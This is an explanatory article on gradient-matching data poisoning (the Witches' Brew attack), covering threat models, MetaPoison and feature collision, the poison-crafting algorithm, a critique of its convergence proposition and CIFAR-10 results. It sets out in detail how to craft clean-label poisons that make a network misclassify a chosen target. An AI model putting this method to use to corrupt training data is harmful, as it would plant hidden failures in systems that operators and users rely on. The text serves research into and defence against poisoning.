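# Gradient-matching data poisoning of neural networks trained from scratch

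## Poisoning a classifier that is trained from scratch

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Some attacks lower the model's overall accuracy. Others are targeted and cause the model to make a chosen mistake on one chosen image while otherwise working normally.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues introduced gradient matching, a targeted poisoning attack on image classifiers, in *Witches' Brew* (2020, published at ICLR 2021). Earlier methods worked mainly against fine-tuning, in which the victim takes a network that someone else has already trained and adjusts it to a new task. Gradient matching also works against training from scratch, in which the victim starts from random numbers. This is harder, and most earlier methods failed at it.

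### How training works

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "bird". The class with the highest score is its answer. In a neural network this function contains a large number of adjustable values, often millions, called weights, and training is the search for good weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's scores for an image fit the image's label. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

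$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together, ∇ for the gradient, and α for the size of the step.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random group of images, called a mini-batch, because computing it over every training image before each step would be slow. It takes a step, then moves on to the next mini-batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With 128 images in a mini-batch, an epoch takes 391 steps, so the 40 epochs for which Geiping and colleagues trained their networks take about 15,600 steps.

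Three parts of this process are random. The weights start from random values (random initialisation). The training program shuffles the images before every epoch, so nobody knows beforehand which images will share a mini-batch. Most practitioners also use data augmentation, in which the program randomly shifts, crops or mirrors each image every time it is used, so that the network does not depend on exact pixel positions. A single number, the seed, can fix all three. Two people who train the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) on the same images with different seeds get different weights, and their networks may classify a particular image differently.

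### What the attacker can do

Geiping and colleagues explain their threat model, the powers they grant the attacker, with the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants the system to classify one particular bag (the target) as safe (the adversarial class). The attacker can modify a small part of the training set and slightly alters some pictures in it. A human inspector checks the entire training set, notices nothing, and labels the altered pictures correctly. The operator trains the system, finds normal accuracy on separate validation images, and puts it into service. The system works normally until it scans the attacker's bag, which it classifies as safe.

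The altered pictures, called poisons, come from the adversarial class, so they show safe luggage and carry the label "safe". This makes the attack clean-label, meaning that an inspector who compares each picture with its label finds no error. The attacker can alter only a small share of the training set, called the budget, which is usually below 1%. No pixel value may change by more than the perturbation bound ε, which is typically 16 or less on a scale from 0 to 255.

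Geiping and colleagues start from a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not the initial weights, the order of the images or the random augmentations. The attacker cannot influence training after handing over the data, and it cannot alter the target image. This last restriction distinguishes poisoning from the better-known evasion attack, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters the image given to an already trained network.

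The poisons therefore have to work on a network that does not yet exist when the attacker computes them. Fooling one trained network once would prove little, so Geiping and colleagues train new victim networks on the finished poisons and count how many give the target the adversarial class. Any other wrong class counts as a failure. The scanner is an illustration; the experiments use public image collections.

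### Two nested problems

The attacker has to cause the mistake through small changes to correctly labelled pictures, because an inspector would see a dangerous bag marked "safe". Without this clean-label condition, the attacker could simply put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label, and ordinary training would teach the network the mistake.

Written as mathematics, this is a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation problem:

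$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The right-hand part, the inner problem, is the victim's ordinary training. The victim looks for the weights θ that give the network F the lowest average loss over N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The attacker has added a change Δᵢ to some of these images; for the others, Δᵢ is zero. In the left-hand part, the outer problem, the attacker looks for the changes that minimize the adversarial loss, which is the trained network's loss on the target xᵗ when the target is labeled with the adversarial class yᵃᵈᵛ. These changes must come from the set 𝒞 of changes that respect the budget and the perturbation bound.

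The obvious way to solve the outer problem is again to follow a gradient. For each poison pixel, the attacker would compute how the adversarial loss after training would change if the pixel were slightly brighter, and adjust the pixel accordingly. But the pixel affects that loss only through the final weights, which result from thousands of training steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the chain of derivatives runs through all of them.

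For simpler models, if the inner problem has a well-defined minimum that training reaches exactly, one can differentiate the condition that holds at the minimum and ignore the training steps that led there. Researchers poisoned support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in this way. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that the calculation involves a matrix with one row and one column per weight, and that the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. For ten million weights, the matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries. Neural networks also rarely reach an exact minimum.

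The remaining option is to differentiate backwards through the training path itself, which requires the weights from every step. Ten million weights take up 40 megabytes at four bytes each, so storing them for all 15,600 steps of the CIFAR-10 run above would take more than 600 gigabytes, and the attacker would have to repeat the whole process after each adjustment of the poisons. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this storage by running training in reverse, recomputing the earlier weights from the later ones. They also cut training short, to between 60 and 200 iterations in their main experiments, and optimised one poison at a time. This was enough for small models but did not give a workable attack on deep networks.

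The memory problem has since become less severe. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that the naive calculation needs terabytes even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few intermediate states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. It gives exact gradients through the training of models with billions of weights. Yet for standard training routines these gradients were often infinite and of little use, so the researchers had to alter the routine before they could optimise with them, for instance by moving certain layers. Their poisoning test also had a different aim, which was to reduce the overall accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it did so from 92% to 78%. REPLAY depends on fixing every random choice in the run. An attacker in the luggage scenario controls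 neither the victim's routine nor its seed, and an exact gradient for one seed may be a poor guide to another.

### Why feature collision fails

Before 2020 most clean-label attacks avoided the two-level problem altogether and relied on a rule of thumb called feature collision. It treats a trained network as two parts. The earlier layers, the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers that describe its content, and the last layer draws boundaries between the classes in the space of these numbers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, computed a poison p from an ordinary image b of the adversarial class and a target t:

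$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features f towards those of the target, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the ordinary image, and β sets the balance between the two. The result looks like a dog to a person, but its features are close to those of the target fish. If the victim keeps the feature extractor frozen and trains only the last layer, training rotates the boundary to put the poison, which is labelled "dog", on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up there too. The rotation averaged 23 degrees in these experiments. One poison was enough for every target that Shafahi and colleagues tried in this setting.

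The attack depends on the feature extractor staying fixed. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, a single poison failed. Their plots of the feature space show that the early layers changed until the poison, a frog made to resemble an airplane, was back among the other frogs, while the target airplane stayed among the airplanes. The decision boundary hardly moved. The collision had exploited a flaw in the original extractor, and training on the correctly labelled poison removed it.

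The remedy was to use about 50 poisons and blend a copy of the target into each at up to 30% opacity. Such a blend can shift a pixel value by as much as 76, far beyond a perturbation bound of 16. This was still an easy case for the attacker, because the network started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten more epochs at a very low learning rate. A victim who trains from scratch has no feature extractor at the start. The attacker can only make the poisons collide with the target in another network's features, and the victim then learns new features from a training set that already contains the poisons and their correct labels.

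Later variants do not remove this difficulty. Convex Polytope and its successor, Bullseye Polytope (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020), surround the target with several poisons in the feature spaces of several networks. This helps when the attacker does not know which pretrained extractor the victim uses, but both attacks still assume the victim uses one. In an independent benchmark that trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, all such attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, Aghakhani and colleagues cite a result from the same benchmark in which Bullseye Polytope beat gradient matching on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset. They call this surprising for a method built for transfer learning, and nothing in its design explains it.

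### MetaPoison and its cost

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It approximately solves the two-level problem by replacing the full training run with two steps. The attacker partly trains its own network, called a surrogate, and then trains it for two ordinary steps on data that include the poisons. The method then measures the adversarial loss and differentiates back through those two steps to the poison pixels, a technique called unrolling. Two steps fit easily into memory, and the method assumes that poisons which push the weights slightly in the right direction over two steps will keep doing so over thousands.

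Poisons computed on one surrogate fit that surrogate's weights at that moment and have little effect on a fresh network. Huang and colleagues therefore use 24 surrogates at once, each at a different stage of training, and average the adversarial loss over them. After every adjustment of the poisons, each surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the end of its schedule starts again from new random weights. The poisons therefore have to work early and late in training and for many initialisations.

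Tests in the appendices to *MetaPoison* (2020) support this design. Poisons from a single surrogate were ineffective. The attack succeeded in 60% of 100 victim trainings with restarts from new random weights, and in 51% without them. One unrolled step was too few, but anything from two to nine gave about the same result. The loss curves also support relying on small pushes. In a test at a budget of 10%, the average adversarial loss two steps ahead never fell far enough for the surrogates to misclassify the target, yet victims trained fully on these poisons did misclassify it.

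The price is computing time. Geiping and colleagues, who include all five authors of MetaPoison, work it out in epochs of normal training. Each adjustment of the poisons involves three steps per surrogate, two unrolled and one on clean data, and each of these passes through roughly the whole training set. Differentiating back through the steps doubles the work. With 60 adjustments and 24 surrogates this makes

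$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640 \text{ epochs.}$$

The total also includes the pretraining that brings the surrogates to their different stages, which takes no epochs for the first, one for the second, and so on up to 23. *Witches' Brew* gives the sum of these epochs as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the numbers from 0 to 23 add up to 276, which makes the total 8,916. With either total, the attacker trains for over 220 times as many epochs as a victim who trains for 40.

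Huang and colleagues arrive at a lower figure, 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, because they leave out the clean step and the pretraining. In practice they needed about six GPU-hours to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10, which an attacker could easily manage. Larger training sets are harder, because every pass covers the clean images as well as the poisons, so the computation grows with the size of the training set even if the number of poisons stays the same. ImageNet, which researchers commonly use to test full-scale classifiers, has more than a million training images, all much larger than those of CIFAR-10.

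By mid-2020, an attacker could choose between feature collision, which took little compute but needed a pretrained feature extractor, and MetaPoison, which worked on networks trained from scratch but took too much compute for large datasets. Geiping and colleagues developed an attack that worked on networks trained from scratch and took little compute, because it compared gradients on a single trained network and unrolled no training steps.

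## How gradient matching computes a poison

Geiping and colleagues started from the idea of adding the target to the training set with the adversarial class as its label, which the clean-label condition forbids. Deep networks can fit almost any training data, even with wrong labels, so training would reduce the loss on the mislabelled target along with the loss on the other images. Gradient matching is a permitted way to get the same effect.

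A training picture acts on the weights only through its gradient. Two different pictures with the same gradient therefore change the weights in the same way, and the attacker can do without the mislabelled target if correctly labelled pictures produce the gradient that it would have produced:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

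The left side is the adversarial gradient, and the right side is the average gradient of the P poisons with their correct labels. If the two sides matched at all the weights θ the victim passes through, every step that lowers the loss on the poisons would also lower the adversarial loss. In their conference talk slides, Geiping and colleagues call this drop in adversarial loss a side effect of ordinary training.

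Such close agreement is not achievable over a whole training run, because the lengths of gradients change too much along the way. A network that has learned to recognise dogs has a small loss on a picture of a dog, and hence a short gradient. On a fish labelled "dog" the same network has a large loss and usually a long gradient. Geiping and colleagues therefore matched only the direction. Their measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With a for the adversarial gradient and g for the average gradient of the poisons (the left and right sides of the formula above), the attacker minimises

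$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle a,\, g\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|g\|}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) and the double bars for length. Both gradients depend on the weights θ, but only g depends on the changes Δ to the images. The fraction is the alignment, so 𝓑 is 0 when it is perfect. Only the average over all poisons has to match, and a single poison may point elsewhere. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision compares only the output of the feature extractor.

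Earlier attacks may have aligned gradients even though they were not designed to. Geiping and colleagues cite *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) on this point, in which Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the length and direction of poisoned and clean gradients. Hong and colleagues expected attacks on overall accuracy to produce long poison gradients that point in the opposite direction to the clean ones.

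### The algorithm

The attacker first needs a surrogate, an ordinary network trained on clean data. In the basic attack, the surrogate's weights and the target both stay fixed, so the adversarial gradient is constant and needs to be computed only once. The later Sleeper Agent attack retrains the surrogate during the attack.

Next the attacker picks P images of the adversarial class. The clean-label condition does not require this class, since a poison from a third class could also keep its correct label. But images that share a label tend to have similar gradients, and the last layer of the network shows why. There, the gradient for an image is the product of its features f and an error vector, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. For two images, the inner product of these gradients is

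$$\big\langle p - e_y,\; p' - e_{y'}\big\rangle \cdot \big\langle f, f'\big\rangle$$

where p and p′ are the predicted probabilities, and e is a list with a 1 at the label and zeros elsewhere. In an untrained ten-class network that gives every class a probability of 0.1, the first factor is 0.9 if the labels agree and −0.1 if they differ. In common architectures the features are never negative, so the second factor is not negative either. Pictures from the adversarial class therefore start on the right side in this layer. Measurements in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) fit this account: the more images in a batch shared a picture's label, the more closely the gradient of the batch resembled that of the picture.

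Every chosen image then receives a random perturbation within the bound, and the attacker repeats the following steps, 250 times in the standard setting:

1. Apply a random shift, crop or mirroring to the altered images, run them through the surrogate, and compute the sum of their gradients with respect to the weights.
2. Compute 𝓑 and differentiate it with respect to the pixels. Since 𝓑 already contains gradients, this is a derivative of a derivative. It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which 𝓑 would change if the pixel became brighter.
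3. Change the pixels by a step of signed Adam.
4. Move every pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

Adam, a standard optimisation method, divides a running average of the derivatives by the square root of a running average of their squares. The signed version uses only the sign of each derivative, +1 or −1. The square of a sign is always 1, so the division has no effect, and each pixel moves by the step size times a weighted average of its recent signs. A pixel therefore moves by the full step size if its sign stays the same, even when its derivative is tiny, and hardly moves if its sign keeps flipping. The step size shrinks as the optimisation goes on.

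The fourth step, projection, keeps each pixel within the perturbation bound. With a bound of 16, a pixel that started at 120 may take any value from 104 to 136. If an update takes it to 139, the projection sets it to 136. The attacker runs the procedure from several random starts, keeps the perturbations with the lowest 𝓑, and replaces the original images with the poisons, leaving the labels unchanged.

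Poison success depends heavily on the number of optimization steps. Geiping and colleagues tested variants of the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, training eight victims for each of ten randomly chosen cases. Poison success was 91.25% with 250 steps and 40% with 50. Replacing the usual classification loss with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which had helped in MetaPoison, lowered success to 77.5%. At a bound of 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be enough, while at a bound of 8 success kept rising with further training of the surrogate.

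The clean images, usually more than 99% of the training set, do not appear in 𝓑. Because the surrogate's weights are fixed, the clean images' gradient does not depend on the perturbations. Including it would only add a constant to the inner product between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of the whole training set, so the best perturbations would be the same. For the cosine this is only approximately true, because the clean images would also change the length in the denominator. MetaPoison has to include the clean images because its surrogates take training steps, and the clean images affect the weights those steps produce.

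Without them, the attack needs little computation. With 500 poisons, 250 steps and eight restarts, the surrogate processes a million altered pictures, as many as in 20 epochs of CIFAR-10. If the second differentiation doubles the work, as in the count for MetaPoison, and the surrogate takes 40 epochs to train, the total is about 80 epochs, compared with nearly 9,000 for MetaPoison. Bisberg and Rose, in their undated *An Analysis of: Witches' Brew*, note that the attack's running time grows with the number of poisons, not the size of the dataset. If the poisons are a fixed percentage of the dataset, however, their number grows with it. Bisberg and Rose add that researchers also use gradient matching for dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller one that trains a network nearly as well.

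The attacker also does not need to know the victim's full training set. A surrogate and the images to be altered are enough.

### An example with two features

A very small model shows the mechanism in numbers. It has two features, two classes and no constant term, and gives a point x the probability σ(w·x) of belonging to the adversarial class, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at zero, so every point has a probability of 0.5. The target is (1, 2), and a training point of the adversarial class lies at (2, −1.25). For a point with that label the gradient of the loss is

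$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot x)\big)\,x$$

which at zero weights is −0.5x. One step of size 1 on the training point gives the weights (1, −0.625). The score of the target is then 1 × 1 − 0.625 × 2 = −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44. Training on this normal example of the adversarial class has made the target look less like the class.

Suppose the attacker may move each feature of the training point by up to 0.5. Raising either feature increases the alignment, so a signed step raises both by the full amount, which moves the point to (2.5, −0.75). No other position within the bound gives a higher alignment.

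| | Original point | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (2, −1.25) | (2.5, −0.75) |
| Alignment with the adversarial gradient | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Angle between the two gradients | 95° | 80° |
| Weights after one step | (1, −0.625) | (1.25, −0.375) |
| Score of the target | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the adversarial class | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial loss (0.69 before the step) | 0.83 | 0.47 |

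The target has crossed the decision boundary, although the poison is still far from it, at a distance of 3.1 compared with 3.4 before. The angle between the poison and target gradients only had to fall below 90 degrees.

In this model, each gradient is its input multiplied by a negative number. The cosine does not depend on the length of either gradient, so the alignment equals the cosine between x and the target for all values of w. An attacker who aligns the gradients at one set of weights has therefore aligned them for the whole training run, and does so by making the poison resemble the target as closely as the bound allows.

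Deep networks have neither property. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021), Charpiat, Girard and colleagues define the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. For a network with a single output, this is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, computed for each input. They also normalise it to lie between −1 and 1. The gradient of the score is the input itself in the logistic model, but in a deep network it also depends on the weights.

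A network with a single hidden unit already behaves differently from the logistic model. Let the score be u · max(0, w·x), with u = 1. At w = (1, 0), the alignment of the poison is 0.40, compared with 0.17 in the logistic model. The original point (2, −1.25), which pushed the target away there, now has a positive alignment of 0.20. At w = (0, 1), the poison gives w·x = −0.75, so the hidden unit outputs zero, the poison's gradient is zero, and training on it has no effect. In a network with millions of weights, the attacker can often turn an image's gradient by a large angle with changes too small to see, but the alignment found on the surrogate may be absent on the victim.

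### What alignment guarantees

Geiping and colleagues support the method with Proposition 1, which they adapted from a classical result of Zoutendijk on gradient descent. Under the proposition, the adversarial loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough relative to the alignment. If the alignment also stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, the adversarial gradient tends to zero, so training approaches a stationary point of the adversarial loss.

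The proof rests on the descent lemma. Assume that the adversarial gradient changes by at most K times the distance that the weights move. Then for any move d,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta+d) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, d\rangle + \frac{K}{2}\|d\|^2$$

The inner product is the change that a straight-line estimate predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can add to it. The victim knows nothing of the adversarial loss and moves by d = −α∇𝓛(θ), where 𝓛 is the average loss on the whole poisoned training set and α the step size. Writing γ for the angle between the two gradients gives

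$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\cos\gamma + \frac{K}{2}\,\alpha^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$$

The second term lowers the adversarial loss in proportion to α, and the third raises it in proportion to α². If cos γ is positive, the second outweighs the third for small enough steps, namely when

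$$\alpha K \;<\; 2\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}$$

The proof in the appendix to *Witches' Brew* gives the same ratio, except that it uses K instead of K/2, which is valid but halves the permitted step size. The proposition in the main text inverts the ratio, putting the training gradient in the numerator. The appendix is correct, because a larger training gradient produces a larger update at a given step size, so the permitted step size must be smaller.

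An example with one weight confirms this. Let the adversarial loss be θ²/2, for which K = 1, and let the victim's weight be θ = 1, where the adversarial gradient is 1 and the training gradient is 10, in the same direction. The formula in the main text allows a step size of 1, which moves the weight to −9 and raises the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 40.5. The formula derived above allows only step sizes below 0.2. At 0.2 the weight moves to −1, where the adversarial loss is again 0.5. Fowl (2022), in his dissertation *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, restored a step size that was missing from one line of the published proof but kept the inverted ratio in the proposition. The attack does not use the condition, so the error does not affect the experiments.

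The second half of the proposition has a more serious gap. Its proof assumes that the victim always uses the largest permitted step size, but the condition only sets an upper limit. Under that assumption, each step lowers the adversarial loss by at least a fixed multiple of ‖∇𝓛ₐdᵥ‖². Since the loss cannot fall without limit, these decreases must shrink to zero, and so must the adversarial gradient.

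Suppose the training loss is (θ − 1)²/2, the adversarial loss is (θ − 2)²/2, and the victim starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. Both gradients point the same way throughout, so the alignment is 1 at every step, and the step size satisfies the corrected condition. The victim converges to θ = 1, where the training gradient vanishes. The adversarial loss has then fallen from 2 to 0.5, but its gradient is still −1. The conditions of the classical theorem rule this out because they also exclude steps that are too short. A victim has no reason to meet such conditions for the adversarial loss, because it doesn't know that loss and chooses step sizes to suit the training loss.

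The first half holds once the ratio is corrected, but the second half needs an extra assumption. When alignment is positive, each sufficiently small step lowers the adversarial loss, but the proposition does not determine how far the loss falls before training ends.

### From the surrogate to the victim

Reaching a stationary point would not be enough for the attacker, because it could be a saddle point or a poor local minimum at which the target keeps its correct class. With ten classes, the network is certain to predict the adversarial class when the adversarial loss is below 0.69 (a probability above one half) and cannot predict it when the loss is above 2.30 (a probability below one tenth). A fall in the loss from 6 to 3 would fit the proposition but leave the target correctly classified.

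The proposition also assumes alignment at nearly all the weights the victim passes through, but the attacker optimises it at a single set of weights that the victim will probably never reach. Geiping and colleagues call this their strongest assumption. They cite evidence that alignment often carries over from one network to another. For example, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when the gradients of surrogate and victim are aligned. That work covered evasion attacks, and poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, so it supports the assumption only by analogy.

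Poisons do not need to transfer between models if the attacker can observe the victim model during training. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) gave the attacker the current weights at every step and let it compute new poisons for them. The attacker matched gradients designed to ruin the model, and reduced networks to random-guess accuracy by poisoning as little as 1% of the data. An attacker who has to publish finished images before training starts cannot update the poisons this way.

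The third difficulty is that 𝓑 contains only the poisons, whereas the victim follows the gradient of all the data. At a budget of 1%, the inner product that decides whether the adversarial loss falls is

$$\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\nabla\mathcal{L}\rangle = 0.99\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\bar g_{\text{clean}}\rangle + 0.01\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\bar g_{\text{poison}}\rangle$$

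where the two g are the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned images. Clean images of the target's true class teach the network to recognise the target correctly, so the clean part is often negative. Suppose its alignment is −0.01 and that of the poisons is 0.5. The average poison gradient then has to be about twice as long as the average clean gradient to turn the sum positive. This is plausible, because the gradients of 49,500 clean images from ten classes partly cancel out, while the poisons share a label and an optimised direction. But it does not follow from a low value of 𝓑.

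In reply, Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training. They trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and one on clean data, and computed the cosine similarity between the adversarial gradient and each mini-batch gradient, averaged over each epoch. This tests the combined gradient of clean and poisoned images, at the weights the victim reaches. The alignment was positive for both networks early in training, then turned negative for the clean network but stayed positive for the poisoned one. The caption in *Witches' Brew* describes the alignment as strictly positive. Fowl later qualified this to "after a small number of epochs", which is still compatible with the proposition.

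The alignment was very small. After epoch 14, the scale of the published plot runs only from −0.03 to 0.01, so the poisoned network's alignment stayed at about 0.01 or less, an angle of more than 89 degrees. Geiping and colleagues argue that only the sign of the alignment matters, because many mini-batches contain no poisoned images or only one. At a budget of 1% and 128 images per mini-batch, about 28% of mini-batches have none and another 36% have exactly one. More than 10,000 steps follow epoch 14, so a slight bias can add up, although the learning rate by then is at most a tenth of its initial value.

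At least for this pair of runs, the measurement is a better response than the proposition to the objections about the surrogate's weights and the clean images, but it doesn't check the proposition's conditions. The average alignment can be positive even if alignment is negative at many steps, and the average counts every step equally, although steps with longer gradients change the adversarial loss more. The victims were also trained with mini-batches, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), whereas the proposition describes plain gradient descent on the full training set. The main evidence that the attack works is therefore the number of newly trained victims that misclassify the target.

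### Cosine or Euclidean distance

Matching the lengths as well as the directions would be closer to the original idea. The attacker would then minimise the squared Euclidean distance between the adversarial gradient a and the average poison gradient g:

$$\|a-g\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|g\|^2 - 2\,\|a\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$$

In the CIFAR-10 test, with eight victim networks trained for each of ten cases, this version succeeded in 61.25% of trainings (49 of 80), compared with 91.25% (73 of 80) for the cosine version. Accuracy on other images was nearly the same, at 92.1% and 92.2%.

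A possible reason is that the optimisation can lower the squared distance by lengthening the poison gradient instead of turning it towards the adversarial gradient. On a trained surrogate, the adversarial gradient is usually long, while the poison gradient is short because it comes from correctly classified images. If their lengths are 10 and 0.1 and their alignment is 0.5, the squared distance is 99.01. Perfect alignment would lower it to 98.01, but doubling the length of the poison gradient without turning it would lower it nearly as far, to 98.04. The optimisation can therefore use up much of the small permitted perturbation on length. The target length is also specific to this surrogate, and the victim's gradients will have different lengths at different stages of training.

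The length of the poison gradient still affects the victim's training. If the gradient were perfectly aligned but negligibly small, the clean images would drown out its effect, and the cosine objective does not prevent this. Geiping and colleagues compared the cosine and Euclidean objectives on ResNet-18s of different widths, where width is the number of channels in the first layers, normally 64. The Euclidean version had the higher success below a width of 16, but it did not improve with width, while the cosine version did and overtook it. They suggest that the cosine version finds vulnerabilities by making better use of wide networks' greater capacity, but they did not test this explanation separately.

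### Recovering the target from its gradient

The cosine objective came from work on privacy. In federated learning, users keep their data on their own devices and send only gradients to a central server. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) showed that the server can reconstruct a user's picture from such a gradient. The server starts with an arbitrary image and changes the pixels, again with signed Adam, until the image's gradient points in the same direction as the user's. The only addition to the cosine objective is a term that favours smooth images.

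Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues ignore the gradient's length because, they argue, it mainly reflects how well the network already fits the picture. The direction carries information about the picture itself, because the angle between the gradients of two images measures how much a step on one changes the prediction for the other. They tested their cosine method against an earlier one based on Euclidean distance, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher the closer a reconstruction is to the original. The earlier method did far better on a small untrained network, scoring 46.3 against 18.0, but the cosine method scored higher on a trained ResNet, with 14.0 against 6.9. The two methods also used different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cosine.

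Poisoning without a perturbation bound is a special case of the same problem. With ε = 255, one poison and one target, the attacker looks for any image whose gradient, under the adversarial label, points in the direction of the adversarial gradient. The target itself is a perfect solution. Its alignment is 1 at all weights, so the attack doesn't depend on transfer from the surrogate to the victim, but using the target is the forbidden shortcut. Geiping and colleagues use this limiting case to argue that larger perturbations plausibly transfer better. It doesn't guarantee transfer at a bound of 16, where the poisons must still look like dogs or safe bags.

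Even without a bound, the optimisation may find the target only approximately. The reconstructions from trained networks were recognisable but imprecise. They drifted towards typical features of the class, and objects shifted position or appeared twice.

An arbitrary malicious gradient may have no matching image. Bouaziz and colleagues, whose attack matched gradients that did not come from any image, point out that a CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a common network has weights. The adversarial gradient does come from an image, so an exact match exists, but the perturbation bound and the inspector keep the attacker from using it. The attacker instead has to find the best alignment by adjusting the 500 poisons of a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, which have about 1.5 million pixel values in total, each of which may change by at most 16.

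## Surviving augmentation and a new initialisation on CIFAR-10

With a 1% budget, the 500 poisoned images have to work on a victim whose training starts from different weights than the surrogate's, uses a different image order, and randomly crops and mirrors the images. Because of these differences, the same poisoned dataset can work on one victim and fail on another. Success also depends on the target image. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found large differences in success among 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10. An experiment with one target and one victim would therefore be weak evidence of how well the attack works in general.

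### Ten targets and eighty victims

Geiping and colleagues used ten cases, each with a randomly drawn target and its class, adversarial class, and set of images to alter. For each case, they computed one poisoned dataset, trained eight newly initialised victims on it, and recorded the share that classified the target as the adversarial class. They report poison success as the mean of the ten shares, with the standard error of that mean. Each percentage therefore comes from 80 trained networks but only ten targets.

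Geiping and colleagues drew their pairs at random because earlier researchers had picked pairs such as birds and dogs, which risked a misleading average. Ten draws still cover CIFAR-10 thinly, with three cars among the targets and no birds, deer, horses or ships. They reused the same ten cases for every variant of the attack, which makes comparisons fairer, and tuned their settings on other cases. They advise later researchers to draw new pairs, and more of them if possible, so that the field does not tune its attacks to these ten.

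The victim was usually a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 14, 24 and 35. Augmentation added a border of four black pixels around each image, cropped the result to a random 32 × 32 square and mirrored it half the time.

### Optimising through the augmentation

Augmentation reduced poison success more than a new initialisation or image order did. When neither the attacker nor the victim augmented, all 80 victims misclassified the target, although each had new initial weights and a new image order. Poison success fell to 32.5% when only the victim augmented and rose to 91.25% when both did. All three results are for a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16.

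This may be because the victim rarely trains on a picture in its original form. The square can take nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, each with or without mirroring, which makes 162 versions of every picture. An attacker who does not augment optimises only the original. The victim uses each picture 40 times, once per epoch, so there is a (161/162)⁴⁰, or 78%, chance that it never uses a given poison in its original form. Many of the other versions differ from the original only by a shift of a pixel or two, but even that may be enough to disrupt a perturbation that relies on exact pixel positions.

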